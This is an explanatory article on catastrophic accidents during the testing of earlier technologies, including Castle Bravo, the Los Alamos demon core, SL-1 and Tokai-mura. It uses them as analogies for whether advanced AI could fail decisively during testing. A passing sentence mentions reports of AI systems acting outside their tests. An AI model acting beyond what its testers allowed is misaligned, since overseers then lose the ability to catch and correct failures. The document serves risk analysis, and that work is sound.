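# Catastrophic accidents during the testing and development of earlier technologies

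## What counts as a test-phase accident

A test-phase accident happens while people are still developing or testing a technology, before its routine use. Several well-known disasters fit this definition. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released far more energy than its designers had predicted, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a fishing boat. In 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Two physicists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, received fatal doses of radiation in 1945 and 1946 while experimenting with the same sphere of plutonium. Much safety planning relies on engineers finding and correcting small failures during ordinary use before large ones follow. This approach comes too late if a technology can do its worst damage while its makers are still testing it.

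The question now matters for artificial intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see "both benefits and risks as arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". Deployment means making a system available for use. They expect organisations to try a system on less critical work first, where people can find and correct its faults (the deployment-feedback view). Under the opposing first-attempt view, the first trial of a sufficiently capable system could bring the decisive failure, with no chance to correct it.

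### Routine use and the hard cases

Routine use means operation for the intended purpose, by or for ordinary users, after the technology has been accepted as ready. "Technology" here means a particular design, not a whole industry. In February 1971, for example, experimenters at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow had an accident while comparing materials to place around a new reactor core. Nuclear power stations had been selling electricity for more than a decade, but this core was still on a test stand, so the accident belongs to the test phase.

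The definition of "accident" also needs a limit, because engineers sometimes destroy a machine on purpose. In 1954 a team in Idaho deliberately destroyed a small reactor, BORAX-I, which released 135 megajoules of energy instead of the predicted 80. *A Review of Criticality Accidents 2000 Revision* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), a catalogue of accidental nuclear chain reactions, includes the event but calls it an accident "only in the sense that it was larger than expected". The same rule makes sense for planned destruction in general, so only the unplanned part should count as an accident.

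Some cases are borderline however the definition is worded. SL-1 was a small reactor in Idaho that the US Army had ordered as a prototype for power plants at remote bases. It had run for about two years when it exploded on 3 January 1961, killing the three men on duty. The explosion counts as a test-phase accident because SL-1 was still a prototype, and the Army had not yet supplied a plant of this design to any of the bases it was meant for. One could instead call it an accident of daily operation, since the men were reassembling the reactor after routine maintenance, not running an experiment.

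The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 poses the reverse problem. It began during a safety test, but the power station was already supplying the grid, and its reactor design was in service elsewhere. Under the definition above it counts as routine use, though it would count as a test-phase accident if accidents were sorted by what the operators were doing at the time.

Drugs have a clearer boundary, because a regulator's approval marks the date of acceptance. Before approval, a drug goes through laboratory and animal tests, a first-in-human trial, and then larger trials in patients. Harm to people who take the drug in its first months on the market is harm in routine use. The boundary is still a little artificial, because a side effect that affects one patient in 50,000 will probably not appear in trials with a few thousand participants. For rare side effects, the early rollout is in effect a test.

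The accident at Tokai-mura, Japan, is the hardest example to classify. On 30 September 1999, three workers at the company JCO were preparing a special batch of uranium solution for an experimental reactor. They worked in the Fuel Conversion Test Building, which JCO used only occasionally, for special projects. To save trouble, they poured the solution into a wide tank instead of the narrow columns that the licence prescribed, and this started a chain reaction that lasted nearly twenty hours. Two of the workers died, and measurable radiation reached members of the public outside the plant. Despite the building's name and the unusual job, JCO was filling an order in a licensed plant, and the licence stated that an accident of this kind was not credible. The plant had already been accepted as ready for use, so the deaths belong to routine use. They also show that unusual work can be dangerous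 long after the test phase has ended.

### Chain reactions and radiation doses

A wide tank is more dangerous than a narrow column because of how a chain reaction sustains itself. Some heavy atoms, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium-239, can split when the nucleus absorbs a neutron. This fission releases energy and usually two or three new neutrons, which can split further nuclei. The course of the reaction depends on the multiplication factor, *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission directly causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. If *k* equals 1, the reaction just sustains itself and the material is critical, as in every power reactor running at a steady level. If *k* is above 1, each generation of fissions is larger than the last.

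Neutrons that escape through the surface cause no fissions. A squat tank has less surface for its volume than a narrow column with the same contents, so it loses fewer neutrons and has a higher *k*. Nearby objects, called reflectors, can also raise *k* by scattering escaping neutrons back. Minnema, an adviser at the US Department of Energy, includes walls, floors and even human bodies among them in the training text *Criticality Safety Principles for Health Physicists*. Control rods contain a substance that absorbs neutrons, such as boron or hafnium, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Control rod* entry. Pushing a rod into a reactor therefore lowers *k*, and pulling it out raises *k*.

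Control of this sort is possible only because some neutrons arrive late. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, appear within about a billionth of a second of the fission, too quickly for machinery to respond. The fragments of the split nuclei release the rest, the delayed neutrons, over a period ranging from fractions of a second to almost a minute. Minnema gives the delayed fraction, β, as about 0.65 per cent for uranium-235 and about 0.2 per cent for plutonium-239. While *k* is between 1 and 1 + β, the reaction needs the delayed neutrons to grow, so it grows slowly enough to leave time to move a rod. At *k* = 1 + β the material is prompt critical, meaning that the prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction. The controllable band ends at about 1.0065 for uranium-235 and about 1.002 for plutonium-239. Engineers call the width of this band one dollar and a hundredth of it one cent.

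Beyond prompt critical, the power rises exponentially. The period is the time it takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. In the SL-1 accident the period was about four milliseconds, and growth at that rate for 40 milliseconds multiplies the power about 22,000 times. The burst usually stops on its own because the heat expands the material or boils the water around it, which lowers *k*. The typical result is an intense flash of radiation, and sometimes a steam explosion in a reactor full of water, but nothing like a nuclear bomb.

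An accident may also come without a small warning, because material can pass the prompt critical point while hardly any free neutrons are present. Neither workers nor ordinary radiation monitors can then detect anything until a stray neutron starts the chain reaction.

The gray measures the energy that radiation deposits in the body. One gray is one joule per kilogram, and the rad, used in older reports, is a hundredth of a gray. According to *Acute Radiation Syndrome*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a dose above roughly 0.7 gray to most of the body within minutes causes radiation sickness. Some people die after 1.2 gray, the dose that kills half of those exposed within 60 days is between about 2.5 and 5 gray, and about 10 gray kills everyone. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Health Impacts from Acute Radiation Exposure* (2003) puts the dose that kills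 half at around 4.5 gray with minimal medical care. The two estimates are not quite comparable because the laboratory's is a dose measured in open air and the CDC's is the dose inside the patient.

Neutrons do the same harm as gamma rays at lower doses. Safety specialists therefore weight the dose by radiation type and state the result in sieverts or in the older rem (100 rem equal one sievert). The doses at Tokai-mura, stated in a similar weighted unit called the gray-equivalent, fit the medical ranges fairly well. One of the two men at the tank received an estimated 16 to 20 gray-equivalent and died after 82 days. The other received an estimated 6 to 10 and died after 210 days. Their colleague, at a desk a few metres away, received between 1 and 4.5 and left hospital after almost three months.

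### What each kind of evidence can show

Official investigations give the fullest account of how an accident came about. In a catalogue of nuclear accidents published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, McLaughlin and colleagues reviewed the records of 22 accidents in plants that process nuclear material. They concluded that every one had several causes and that equipment failure played a minor part or none. But boards of inquiry meet after disasters, while uneventful tests and many near misses leave few records, so investigations alone cannot show how often a given mistake leads to harm. Investigators also have less evidence when witnesses die or instruments miss the event. All three SL-1 operators died, so the explanation of what they did rests on evidence that the catalogue describes as "circumstantial, but convincing". The catalogue does not attempt to reconstruct a 1997 accident at a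 fuel factory in Novosibirsk because the records lacked the necessary technical detail.

The processing plants had no reported accidents in their first decade, then about one a year in Russia and one a year in the United States around 1960, and later about one every ten years. Many of these accidents happened during non-routine work, but McLaughlin and colleagues consider the number of accidents too small to support a strong conclusion that unfamiliar operations are more dangerous.

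Counts also depend on definitions. Los Alamos National Laboratory's catalogue excludes large power reactors and so omits Chernobyl, which Minnema classes as a criticality accident. The catalogue attributes 12 deaths to critical experiments and small reactors and 9 to processing. Three of the 12 were the SL-1 crew, whose deaths could be assigned to routine operation. Three of the 9 died in 1958 at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium complex, when a uranium solution became prompt critical in an experiment vessel, so their deaths could be assigned to experiments. Depending on those two decisions, experiments and small reactors account for 9 to 15 of the 21 deaths. A claim that testing kills more or fewer people than use has to hold up under changes of that size. It also needs a common measure of exposure, such as deaths per hour of operation or per participant, since far fewer people take part in tests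 than live with the finished product.

Planned destructive experiments avoid some of these problems because engineers write down a prediction, force the failure, and record it with instruments. But engineers can only plan experiments for failures that someone has already thought of. Probability theory sets an upper limit on how much safety a run of successful tests can demonstrate, provided that the tests resemble later use.

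Regulatory records show when rules were introduced after an accident and often which accident prompted them, but a rule's existence does not prove that fewer people died afterwards. Archives matter most where governments hid what had happened, and they can change the accident counts. Of the 22 processing accidents, 13 took place in Russia, and the full Russian list entered the catalogue only in the 2000 edition, after Russian and American specialists began exchanging information in the early 1990s. Reports on AI systems that acted outside their tests are the newest material and the only kind that bears directly on the AI dispute. Reactors, rockets and drugs are relevant by analogy, and the strength of the analogy depends on whether AI tests share the features that made the older tests dangerous.

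## The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954

Castle Bravo was the first of six American nuclear tests in Operation Castle, held in the Marshall Islands in the central Pacific. A joint military and civilian task force fired it at Bikini Atoll early on 1 March 1954. The designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equivalent to the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was 15 megatons. It remains the largest explosion the United States has set off. According to *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history written for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, it was also the only American nuclear test to cause prompt harm to civilians. The predictions of the yield and of where the radioactive debris would fall were both wrong, but for different reasons, and a correct yield figure would not have kept the debris off the islands.

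### Why the yield was 15 megatons

A hydrogen bomb gets part of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei. The easiest fusion to start is between deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Tritium is scarce and decays within years, so a practical weapon has to make its own as it explodes. The first American hydrogen device, Ivy Mike, used liquid deuterium in its November 1952 test. It needed refrigeration, weighed 36 tonnes and filled a three-storey building. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a device that a bomber could carry, and the United States started an emergency programme to match it. Bravo's device used lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, as its fuel. It weighed less than 11 tonnes, according to the Brookings commentary *Castle Bravo* (2014).

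The lithium is there to make tritium. About 40 per cent of it was lithium-6, and the remaining 60 per cent was the heavier and more common lithium-7. A fission bomb inside the device supplied the heat and the first neutrons, and three reactions followed. The energies are in millions of electronvolts (MeV), a unit suited to single nuclei:

- lithium-6 + neutron → tritium + helium + 4.8 MeV
- tritium + deuterium → helium + neutron + 17.6 MeV
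- lithium-7 + fast neutron → tritium + helium + slower neutron − 2.5 MeV

The first two reactions form a loop. A neutron splits lithium-6, producing tritium, which fuses with deuterium and releases another neutron. Each cycle releases about 22 MeV and leaves the number of neutrons unchanged. The 6-megaton prediction was based mainly on this loop.

Unlike lithium-6, lithium-7 absorbs energy when it reacts with a neutron, so only a fast neutron can cause the reaction. Fusion of deuterium and tritium produces such neutrons, with about 14 MeV each. The lithium-7 reaction absorbs 2.5 MeV, but the tritium it makes then releases 17.6 MeV by fusing. The reaction also leaves the original neutron free, and the fusion releases a second one. Some of the extra neutrons made more tritium from the lithium-6. Others struck the uranium around the fuel, where each fission releases about 200 MeV, more than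 ten times as much as a fusion. *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013), a historian's account of the test, attributes 10 of the 15 megatons to fission. Because fission leaves behind intensely radioactive fragments, that share also determined how much radioactive material the explosion made.

It is less certain whether the designers overlooked the lithium-7 reaction or underestimated it. A reader of Wellerstein's blog quoted the British historian Lorna Arnold, who wrote that they had considered only the lithium-6 and ignored the lithium-7 reaction. Wellerstein doubted the word "ignored" because, as he understood it, they had already planned to test a fuel made of lithium-7 and expected it to burn poorly, so they must have made at least a rough calculation. The exact reason for the error is still classified, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO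 Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents.

The designers had not ruled out a yield of 15 megatons. Brookings gives their prediction as 5 to 6 megatons and Los Alamos National Laboratory gives it as 6 to 7. Wellerstein calls 6 the maximum they predicted, but Kunkle and Ristvet found a radiotelegram of 18 February 1954 in which Los Alamos told the task force's scientific leaders that the yield could reach 15 megatons. Los Alamos did not expect this yield but said it should "be allowed for in safety considerations". Arnold mentions a last-minute warning that arrived too late. If she meant this message, she was wrong about the delay, because Los Alamos sent it eleven days before the test.

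### Why the fallout reached the islands

The task force used the maximum possible yield to plan protection for people, and the probable yield only to protect equipment. William Ogle, who commanded its scientific group, had told planners in December 1953 to set aircraft distances by his own upper limit of more than 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have prevented deaths in the explosion itself. It could not correct the fallout forecast, which was wrong because of an error in the forecasters' model of the cloud.

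Fallout is radioactive debris that drops from a nuclear cloud. The forecasters treated its source as a column 15 miles wide, reaching from the reef to the stratosphere, the calm layer of air that begins at about 60,000 feet in the tropics. They expected debris above that height to stay up or come down too late to matter. Falling at the usual 5,000 feet an hour, it would take more than 12 hours to reach the sea, and by then it would have spread out and lost much of its radioactivity. As safety margins, they counted fallout for 12 hours instead of the 6 that experience suggested, included particles down to 0.07 millimetres instead of 0.1, and widened the contaminated sector by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10.

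Their main evidence was Ivy Mike, a 10.4-megaton explosion at the surface of another atoll. Surveyors could account for only about 5 per cent of Mike's debris, which suggested that the stratosphere had trapped the rest. Wellerstein's simpler explanation is that the fallout had blown over open sea, while the radiation monitors seem to have been only on islands.

This misreading led planners to relax a precaution. Before Mike, the authorities had moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship. For Castle, with a reduced budget, they decided to make every effort to avoid evacuating islanders. Harold Plank, who had directed the sampling aircraft at Mike, reported in July 1953 that some fallout might have come from the top of its cloud, but planners treated this as an academic question. They did keep the rule that high winds must carry the cloud away from inhabited islands.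 The task force's weather officer wanted to relax it, but his superiors refused because nobody had proved that the stratosphere traps debris.

The Bravo device stood on an artificial islet on the reef, and its fireball sucked up about ten million tons of pulverised coral, which became coated with fission products. The cloud rose past 115,000 feet in five minutes, and after ten minutes its top was 75 miles wide and still spreading. Coral breaks into fairly coarse grains that fall quickly even from the stratosphere, and investigators later found particles half a millimetre across on Rongelap Atoll. The fallout therefore came from a source about a hundred miles wide, rather than from a column 15 miles wide. Its centre line passed 45 miles from Rongelap, which would have been a safe distance from the narrower column, but the cloud had a radius of about 50 miles.

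The wind played a smaller part than the public was told. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said on 31 March that the wind had shifted. The commanders' own review found that the important upper winds had differed from the forecast by about ten degrees, an ordinary forecasting error, though in an unfavourable direction. In the worst case, the light winds forecast lower down would blow towards Rongelap, but debris would pass through that layer in an hour or two and drift at most 20 miles before the trade winds carried it back towards Bikini.

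Kunkle and Ristvet have a stake in their subject, since one worked at Los Alamos and the other at the defence agency that published their history. They also rely mostly on records that the task force kept partly to protect the government from legal claims. But their explanation of the fallout has independent support. Oceanographers sampled the sea after a later large shot, Castle Yankee, and found a broad pattern that fits debris falling from a wide cloud top.

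It is less clear whether anyone should have foreseen the fallout. Norair Lulejian, an Air Force officer who worked on fallout models, later claimed that scaling up a small Nevada test would have shown the islands in danger. But Navy scientists had done this months before Bravo, and their scaled-up pattern missed the inhabited atolls. Wellerstein blames the way the test was set up and calls the radiological disaster "utterly avoidable". The device got most of its yield from fission and was fired on a coral reef, which was close to the worst case for fallout.

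The reason for choosing the reef partly supports his criticism, because the need for data increased the fallout. Dropping the device from an aircraft would have greatly reduced the fallout, but the planners rejected this because it would have spoiled their measurements. They fired four of the six Castle shots from barges, partly to limit fallout, but Bravo had to stand on land because its instruments needed long vacuum pipes between the device and a recording station. The winds would also have been somewhat better on 27 or 28 February, when the device was ready, but the orders forbade firing before 1 March.

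The task force used the official Danger Area around the test site to keep foreign observers away, so it offered no protection against fallout. The area was a rectangle about 335 miles long and 150 miles wide. An early version would have cut off the people of Rongelap from Ailinginae, a nearby atoll where they fished and gathered breadfruit, so the Navy moved the eastern boundary to leave both atolls outside. For radiation, the forecasters drew a separate wedge, 15 miles wide at its origin and 500 miles long, and adjusted its direction for the winds before each shot. The rules did not allow the wedge to cover an inhabited island. On 1 March it covered none, because it was based on the same narrow column as the forecast.

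### The people exposed

Powdery fallout began to reach Rongelap, about 110 miles from the explosion, after about five hours. Many islanders took it for snow, and some played in it and ate it, according to Brookings. The task force evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen from the contaminated atolls, but it did not start evacuating the islanders until two days after the test. Ships collected the people of Rongelap on 3 March, and photographs from that day show villagers on Utirik, farther east, still waiting to leave.

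Aerial surveys estimated the total gamma radiation that a person would have received by staying on each atoll. For Bravo alone, the totals were about 190 roentgens (an older unit, roughly a hundredth of a gray) on Rongerik, where the servicemen were stationed, 180 on Rongelap, 60 on Ailinginae and 22 on Utirik. Evacuation should have spared people part of these doses, but the totals exclude radioactive material that people swallowed or inhaled, and aerial surveys could miss a good deal. The surveys gave 5 roentgens for Ailuk, a heavily populated atoll that the task force did not evacuate, while another estimate gave 13. Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 overexposed islanders in all, most of whom apparently were not evacuated.

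The Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations in April 1954 to stop the tests. American officials drafted a reply saying there was "no medical reason to expect any permanent after-effects". This prediction also proved wrong, and the National Security Archive describes the health effects on Rongelap's people as severe. Brookings reports years of health problems, including birth defects, but doesn't give numbers that would show how many Bravo caused. In the spring of 1955 officials were still postponing the islanders' return to Rongelap because conditions there were unsafe.

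The crew of the Lucky Dragon No. 5, a Japanese fishing boat, had no warning of the test. The boat was about 80 miles east of Bikini and 14 miles outside the Danger Area, and American radar and search planes had missed it. According to Brookings, fallout reached it about an hour and a half after the explosion. The accident became public when the 23 men returned home on 14 March. Later research put their exposure at 290 roentgens, compared with the 3.9 that the Atomic Energy Commission allowed its own staff. The men's dose was roughly 2.9 gray, within the range at which the CDC expects half of those exposed to die. Only one crew member died that year, probably in part because the men received the dose over two weeks rather than all at once.

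Aikichi Kuboyama died in September 1954. Brookings gives the cause as acute radiation poisoning, while the National Security Archive gives liver disease that the radiation may have aggravated. Wellerstein notes that Kunkle and Ristvet suggest aggressive treatment may have contributed, including repeated injections of Kuboyama's own blood into his muscles. He would not have needed treatment without the fallout. The United States paid Japan 2 million dollars in January 1955 for losses from Bravo and other tests, and replaced the Danger Area with a zone about ten times as large. Bravo also strengthened the campaign that led to the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

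### What a smaller explosion would have done

Bravo was one of several shots in the series whose yields were wrongly predicted. According to Sonicbomb, a website on nuclear testing, Bravo and one other Castle device produced more than twice their predicted yields, while Koon, the third shot, produced only 0.11 megatons, far less than its designers expected. Koon came from Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. Its failure showed that another device awaiting testing would not work either, so the task force cancelled that test. The table, drawn from Kunkle and Ristvet's history, gives each shot's yield and the dose it would have given a person who stayed on Rongelap.

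| Shot | Actual yield (megatons) | Fired from | Dose on Rongelap (roentgens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 15 | reef | 180 |
| Romeo | 11 | barge | 11 |
| Koon | 0.11 | land | 6 |
| Union | 6.9 | barge | 3.4 |
| Yankee | 13.5 | barge | 1.7 |
| Nectar | 1.69 | barge | 0.3 |

The radiation dose depended on more than yield. Yankee was almost as powerful as Bravo but gave Rongelap about a hundredth of the radiation. Koon, fired on land, gave the atoll more radiation than Yankee did, with less than a hundredth of Yankee's yield. These differences were probably due partly to wind and partly to Yankee being fired on a barge, since an explosion over deep water lifts less solid debris.

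Kunkle and Ristvet use the Union test to argue that Bravo would have contaminated the atolls even at its predicted yield. Union's cloud reached 94,000 feet and was 45 miles wide within ten minutes, far wider than the 15-mile column in the forecast. Their argument is sound, but we cannot infer from it how large the dose would have been.

If Bravo had produced its predicted yield of 6 megatons, with two-thirds still coming from fission, it would have made roughly 40 per cent as much radioactive material. Rongelap's dose would then have fallen from 180 roentgens to about 70, or 0.7 gray, which is roughly where the CDC expects radiation sickness to begin. The dose might well have been lower, because Rongelap was near the edge of the fallout and a narrower cloud would have dropped less there. A shot of the predicted size would probably have contaminated the islands, but it might not have made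 people ill within days. The flawed cloud model put the islanders at risk, and the extra yield made the consequences much worse.

### The calculation that held

Before Trinity, the first nuclear test, in New Mexico in July 1945, physicists on the wartime bomb project had considered a far larger danger. They asked whether the heat of the bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists already knew this was impossible by the time Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument against it in a report of August 1946, so the wartime version may have differed in detail.

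A fusion reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The main loss is radiation, because hot electrons give off energy as they pass nuclei, and air is transparent enough to let most of it escape. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed a rate they considered extravagantly high. They also assumed that all the energy from fusion stayed where it was released, and checked whether hydrogen from steam, or the products of the first reactions, could add much energy.

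The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to start a reaction there. No bomb then under consideration could do that, and radiation escaping from a ball of that size would carry off even more energy. The physicists admitted that the argument was complex and had little experimental support, and they recommended further work.

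The ignition calculation proved more reliable than the Bravo yield prediction, although it had less testing behind it. Physicists first ruled out ignition before anyone had set off a nuclear explosion. Bravo's designers already had the result of Ivy Mike, a larger explosion than the one they predicted, although Mike had burned liquid deuterium and not the new solid fuel. In the ignition calculation, physicists set a limit by assuming the worst wherever they lacked knowledge, so almost any error in the nitrogen rate would have meant that the real risk was lower. The 6-megaton figure for Bravo was a best estimate, which could be wrong in either direction. Los Alamos also calculated an upper limit for Bravo, the 15 megatons in the February telegram, and the actual yield reached that limit but did not exceed it.

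The fallout forecast would have been the hardest of these to judge in advance because it looked cautious. The forecasters had added margins for time, particle size and spread, but not for the width of the cloud. They also assumed that the stratosphere would trap debris, based largely on a single large test in which most of the debris was unaccounted for. Someone reviewing the forecast in February 1954 could have noticed that Rongelap's safety depended on the part with the weakest evidence.

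A calculated limit can also be wrong if the calculation omits a process. The 1946 report left open the possibility of a less simple way of burning. The atmosphere's survival is weak evidence that the reasoning was sound, since nobody would be left to record the other outcome. Better evidence came in 1979, when two physicists at Livermore calculated what a spreading fusion reaction would need and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain one.

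## The demon core, SL-1 and other early reactor accidents

The two physicists who received fatal doses at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946 were deliberately bringing plutonium close to the critical point by hand. Each time, an object slipped and pushed the material past that point. Neither accident came from a miscalculation by experts, as Castle Bravo did. Most of the early reactor accidents also had fairly ordinary causes, such as a wrong switch or a blocked cooling channel. The harm to people depended largely on where they were standing.

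### Two accidents with one plutonium sphere

The sphere, later called the demon core, consisted of two plutonium hemispheres with a thin nickel coat. It weighed 6.2 kilograms and measured about nine centimetres across. It was subcritical on its own, and the physicists wanted to know how much reflecting material would make it critical. They added the reflector in steps and counted neutrons after each one. With a steady neutron source, the count grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *k*), so its reciprocal shrinks towards zero as *k* approaches 1. An experimenter who plots the reciprocal after every step can extend the line to see how close the next step will come to criticality. The method works only if each step is small and easy to undo.

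On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking 4.4-kilogram tungsten carbide bricks around the sphere. He was moving the last brick over the top when the neutron counters showed that it would take the stack past critical. He pulled back, but the brick slipped from his hand and landed in the middle. He quickly pushed it off and started to take the stack apart. He received about 510 rem and died within a month. An Army guard in the building, who had no part in the experiment, received about 50 rem.

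Daghlian got the warning the method is meant to give, and he responded correctly. The weakness was that he held the reflector above the plutonium, where anything he dropped would raise *k*. Six weeks later, physicists repeated the assembly to work out his dose. That run peaked at about 60 cents, below prompt critical, but still produced more than half as many fissions as the accident.

On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was demonstrating the technique to several people with the same sphere and a beryllium reflector. The sphere sat in one hemisphere of the reflector, and he was slowly lowering the other over it, holding it with his left thumb in an opening at the top. One edge of the upper hemisphere touched the lower one, and the opposite edge rested on the tip of a screwdriver. The gap between the hemispheres then closed. In the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*, a witness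 named Cleary recalls a blue light, a wave of intense heat, and Slotin scattering the hemispheres with his hands. Slotin received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The seven others in the room received between 37 and 360 rem, and all survived the immediate effects.

Slotin's assembly probably exceeded prompt critical by about 10 cents, which for plutonium is a change in *k* of only 0.0002. Expansion of the hot metal limited the initial burst, but fissions continued until the experimenter separated the parts. Daghlian's assembly probably stayed together for several seconds and Slotin's for less than half a second. Daghlian's accident released roughly 290 kilojoules, not quite enough to boil a litre of cold water, and Slotin's released less than a third of that. The nickel coat did not break, and the harm came from neutrons and gamma rays at arm's length.

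After Slotin's accident the Los Alamos physicists stopped assembling critical masses by hand and ran their machines from a quarter of a mile away. Hugh Paxton, who worked at the site in its early decades, recalls in the foreword to the catalogue by McLaughlin and colleagues that the operator exclaimed "a disaster!" during the first accidental burst he knew there. Nobody was hurt in that burst or in the later ones he describes. In February 1957 an accidental burst in a uranium machine called Lady Godiva produced about 12 times as many fissions as Daghlian's accident. It warped the metal and brought part of it within 100 degrees of melting, but the operators received no significant dose.

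### The wider record

McLaughlin and colleagues list 38 accidents in critical experiments and small reactors between 1945 and 1997, including two runs in which engineers meant to damage the reactor. Eight of the accidents were fatal. The 31 that happened by the end of 1965 killed six people, and the seven later ones killed six more. These counts cannot give a rate, but they show that accidents became rarer without becoming less deadly. All 12 people who died had been close to the assembly. Los Alamos adopted remote control early, but people elsewhere continued to work beside assemblies that could go critical. A man at Sarov, a Russian weapons laboratory, died after an accident with a uranium sphere in June 1997, half a century after Slotin's accident.

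Shutting down an experiment could itself set off a burst. At Los Alamos in 1951, a machine lifted one of two uranium cylinders out of a water tank to end an experiment. The movement through the water swung the cylinders closer together, and they became prompt critical. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee in 1956, a cadmium sheet fell into a shallow tank of uranium solution to stop the reaction. It probably set off waves that briefly piled the liquid into a more reactive shape. About a millimetre of extra depth was enough to take the solution from critical to prompt critical. Nobody received more than 0.6 rem in either accident.

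The same kind of mistake killed two people at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow on 26 May 1971. The team had finished measuring how many closely spaced fuel rods were needed to reach criticality, and four people had gone into the room to look at the assembly. The supervisor ordered the water drained through the emergency valve, which emptied the tank in under half a minute instead of 15 to 20 minutes. Nobody had calculated whether the structure would hold. The plastic plate under the rods was almost as wide as the tank, so the rush of water bent it, and the rods slid out of their upper holder and spread into a fan. The wider spacing was nearly ideal for a chain reaction, and the tank held 1,790 rods, about seven times the number needed for criticality at that spacing. The other two people in the room survived doses of 700 to 800 rem with lasting damage to their health.

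Instrument readings could also be misleading. At Vinca in Yugoslavia in October 1958, experimenters were raising the level of heavy water (water made with deuterium) in a tank of uranium rods, hoping to stop just below critical. After the last step, two of their three detectors levelled off as expected, but only because they had reached the top of their range while the power was still rising. The third behaved erratically, so the experimenters disconnected it. Several minutes later one of them smelled ozone and realised what was happening. All six people present received radiation doses of between 205 and 433 rem, and one died.

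Other accidents happened after people broke the rules. A technician with 14 years' experience died in Buenos Aires in 1983 after rearranging fuel in a tank that still held water, although the procedure required draining it first. At Los Alamos in 1952, two people independently made the same arithmetic error in calculating how many uranium plates they could safely bring together, and nobody had plotted the required graph, which would have shown the mistake. The crew were working by remote control and received no radiation dose.

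Plants that process nuclear material differ in that their staff never intend to reach criticality and usually know less about the physics. McLaughlin and colleagues report that 18 of the 22 processing accidents happened in rooms where people worked without shielding, and that all but one involved liquids or slurries. None happened during storage or transport, which are easier to control.

A processing accident at the United Nuclear plant in Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, shows how dangerous a plant's first months can be. The plant began recovering uranium from scrap in March 1964. A cleaning solvent picked up more uranium than the designers had expected, so the staff began washing it in small bottles. On 16 July, when there was an unusual amount of solvent to clean, a supervisor let an operator use a much wider mixing tank. This was safe as long as the solvent contained only traces of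 uranium. Eight days later the operator mistook a bottle of concentrated uranium solution for solvent and poured it into the tank. The bottle's label, which was correct, was found on the floor afterwards. The operator received about 10,000 rad and died 49 hours later.

Two managers then entered the building to drain the tank, and one switched off the stirrer. As the liquid settled into a different shape, it apparently went critical again, and they received about 60 and 100 rad without noticing. The plant had been open for 131 days, and no regulator had yet visited it.

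### SL-1

The men on duty at SL-1 did not intend to start a chain reaction. Tardiff (1962), in *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents*, describes the reactor as an Army prototype that closely imitated a plant at a remote base. Its builders set it on dummy piles, to imitate the piles needed on frozen Arctic ground, and shielded it with gravel, which such sites could supply. It produced 3 megawatts of heat, used for heating and to generate 200 kilowatts of electricity. The reactor first went critical in August 1958 and passed a 500-hour test at full power that December. The contractor Combustion Engineering then ran it for the Atomic Energy Commission to train servicemen and test improved parts for later reactors.

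The designers wanted the core to last three years with little attention. They loaded more uranium than it needed at first and offset the excess with neutron-absorbing boron, which is gradually used up. The thin boron strips fixed to the fuel elements bowed and corroded, so the core lost boron and became more reactive. In November 1960 the operators replaced some of the strips with cadmium. By then the shutdown margin, the amount by which the reactor stayed below critical with every control rod in, had shrunk to an estimated 3 per cent from an original 3.5 to 4 per cent. The reactor had only five control rods, which tended to stick, and lifting the central one alone far enough could make the reactor critical.

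On 23 December 1960 the operators shut SL-1 down for maintenance. On the evening of 3 January three servicemen were reconnecting the rod drives, a job that involved lifting rods by hand. The central rod came up about 20 inches (half a metre), and the power rose to roughly 20,000 megawatts, almost 7,000 times the reactor's rating. The burst released about 130 megajoules, close to the energy that wrecked BORAX-I in the planned test of 1954.

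Most of the destructive force came from the water. Heat from the melting fuel turned water in the core to steam, which drove the water above it upwards in one mass. The rising water hit the vessel's lid with a pressure of up to 10,000 pounds per square inch, almost 700 times atmospheric pressure. Engineers call this a water hammer. The whole vessel jumped about nine feet and fell back. Two of the men died at once, and the third died two hours later of a head injury. Radiation in the reactor room measured 500 to 1,000 roentgens an hour, enough to give a fatal dose within an hour. Little radioactivity escaped from the building, although it had ordinary doors and no airtight shell.

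Investigators established with some confidence how SL-1's central rod moved. In *SL-1 Accident* (1961), submitted that May before anyone could take the core apart, the Atomic Energy Commission's board reasoned that the rod must have travelled more than about 20 inches, at close to the greatest speed a person could manage. General Electric's engineers later cut the vessel open and found the rod jammed in its sheath at the 20-inch position. They concluded in their *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962) that only withdrawal by hand fitted the evidence. The team also built a mock-up with a rod of the same weight, and most of the men who tried to lift it did so without much trouble.

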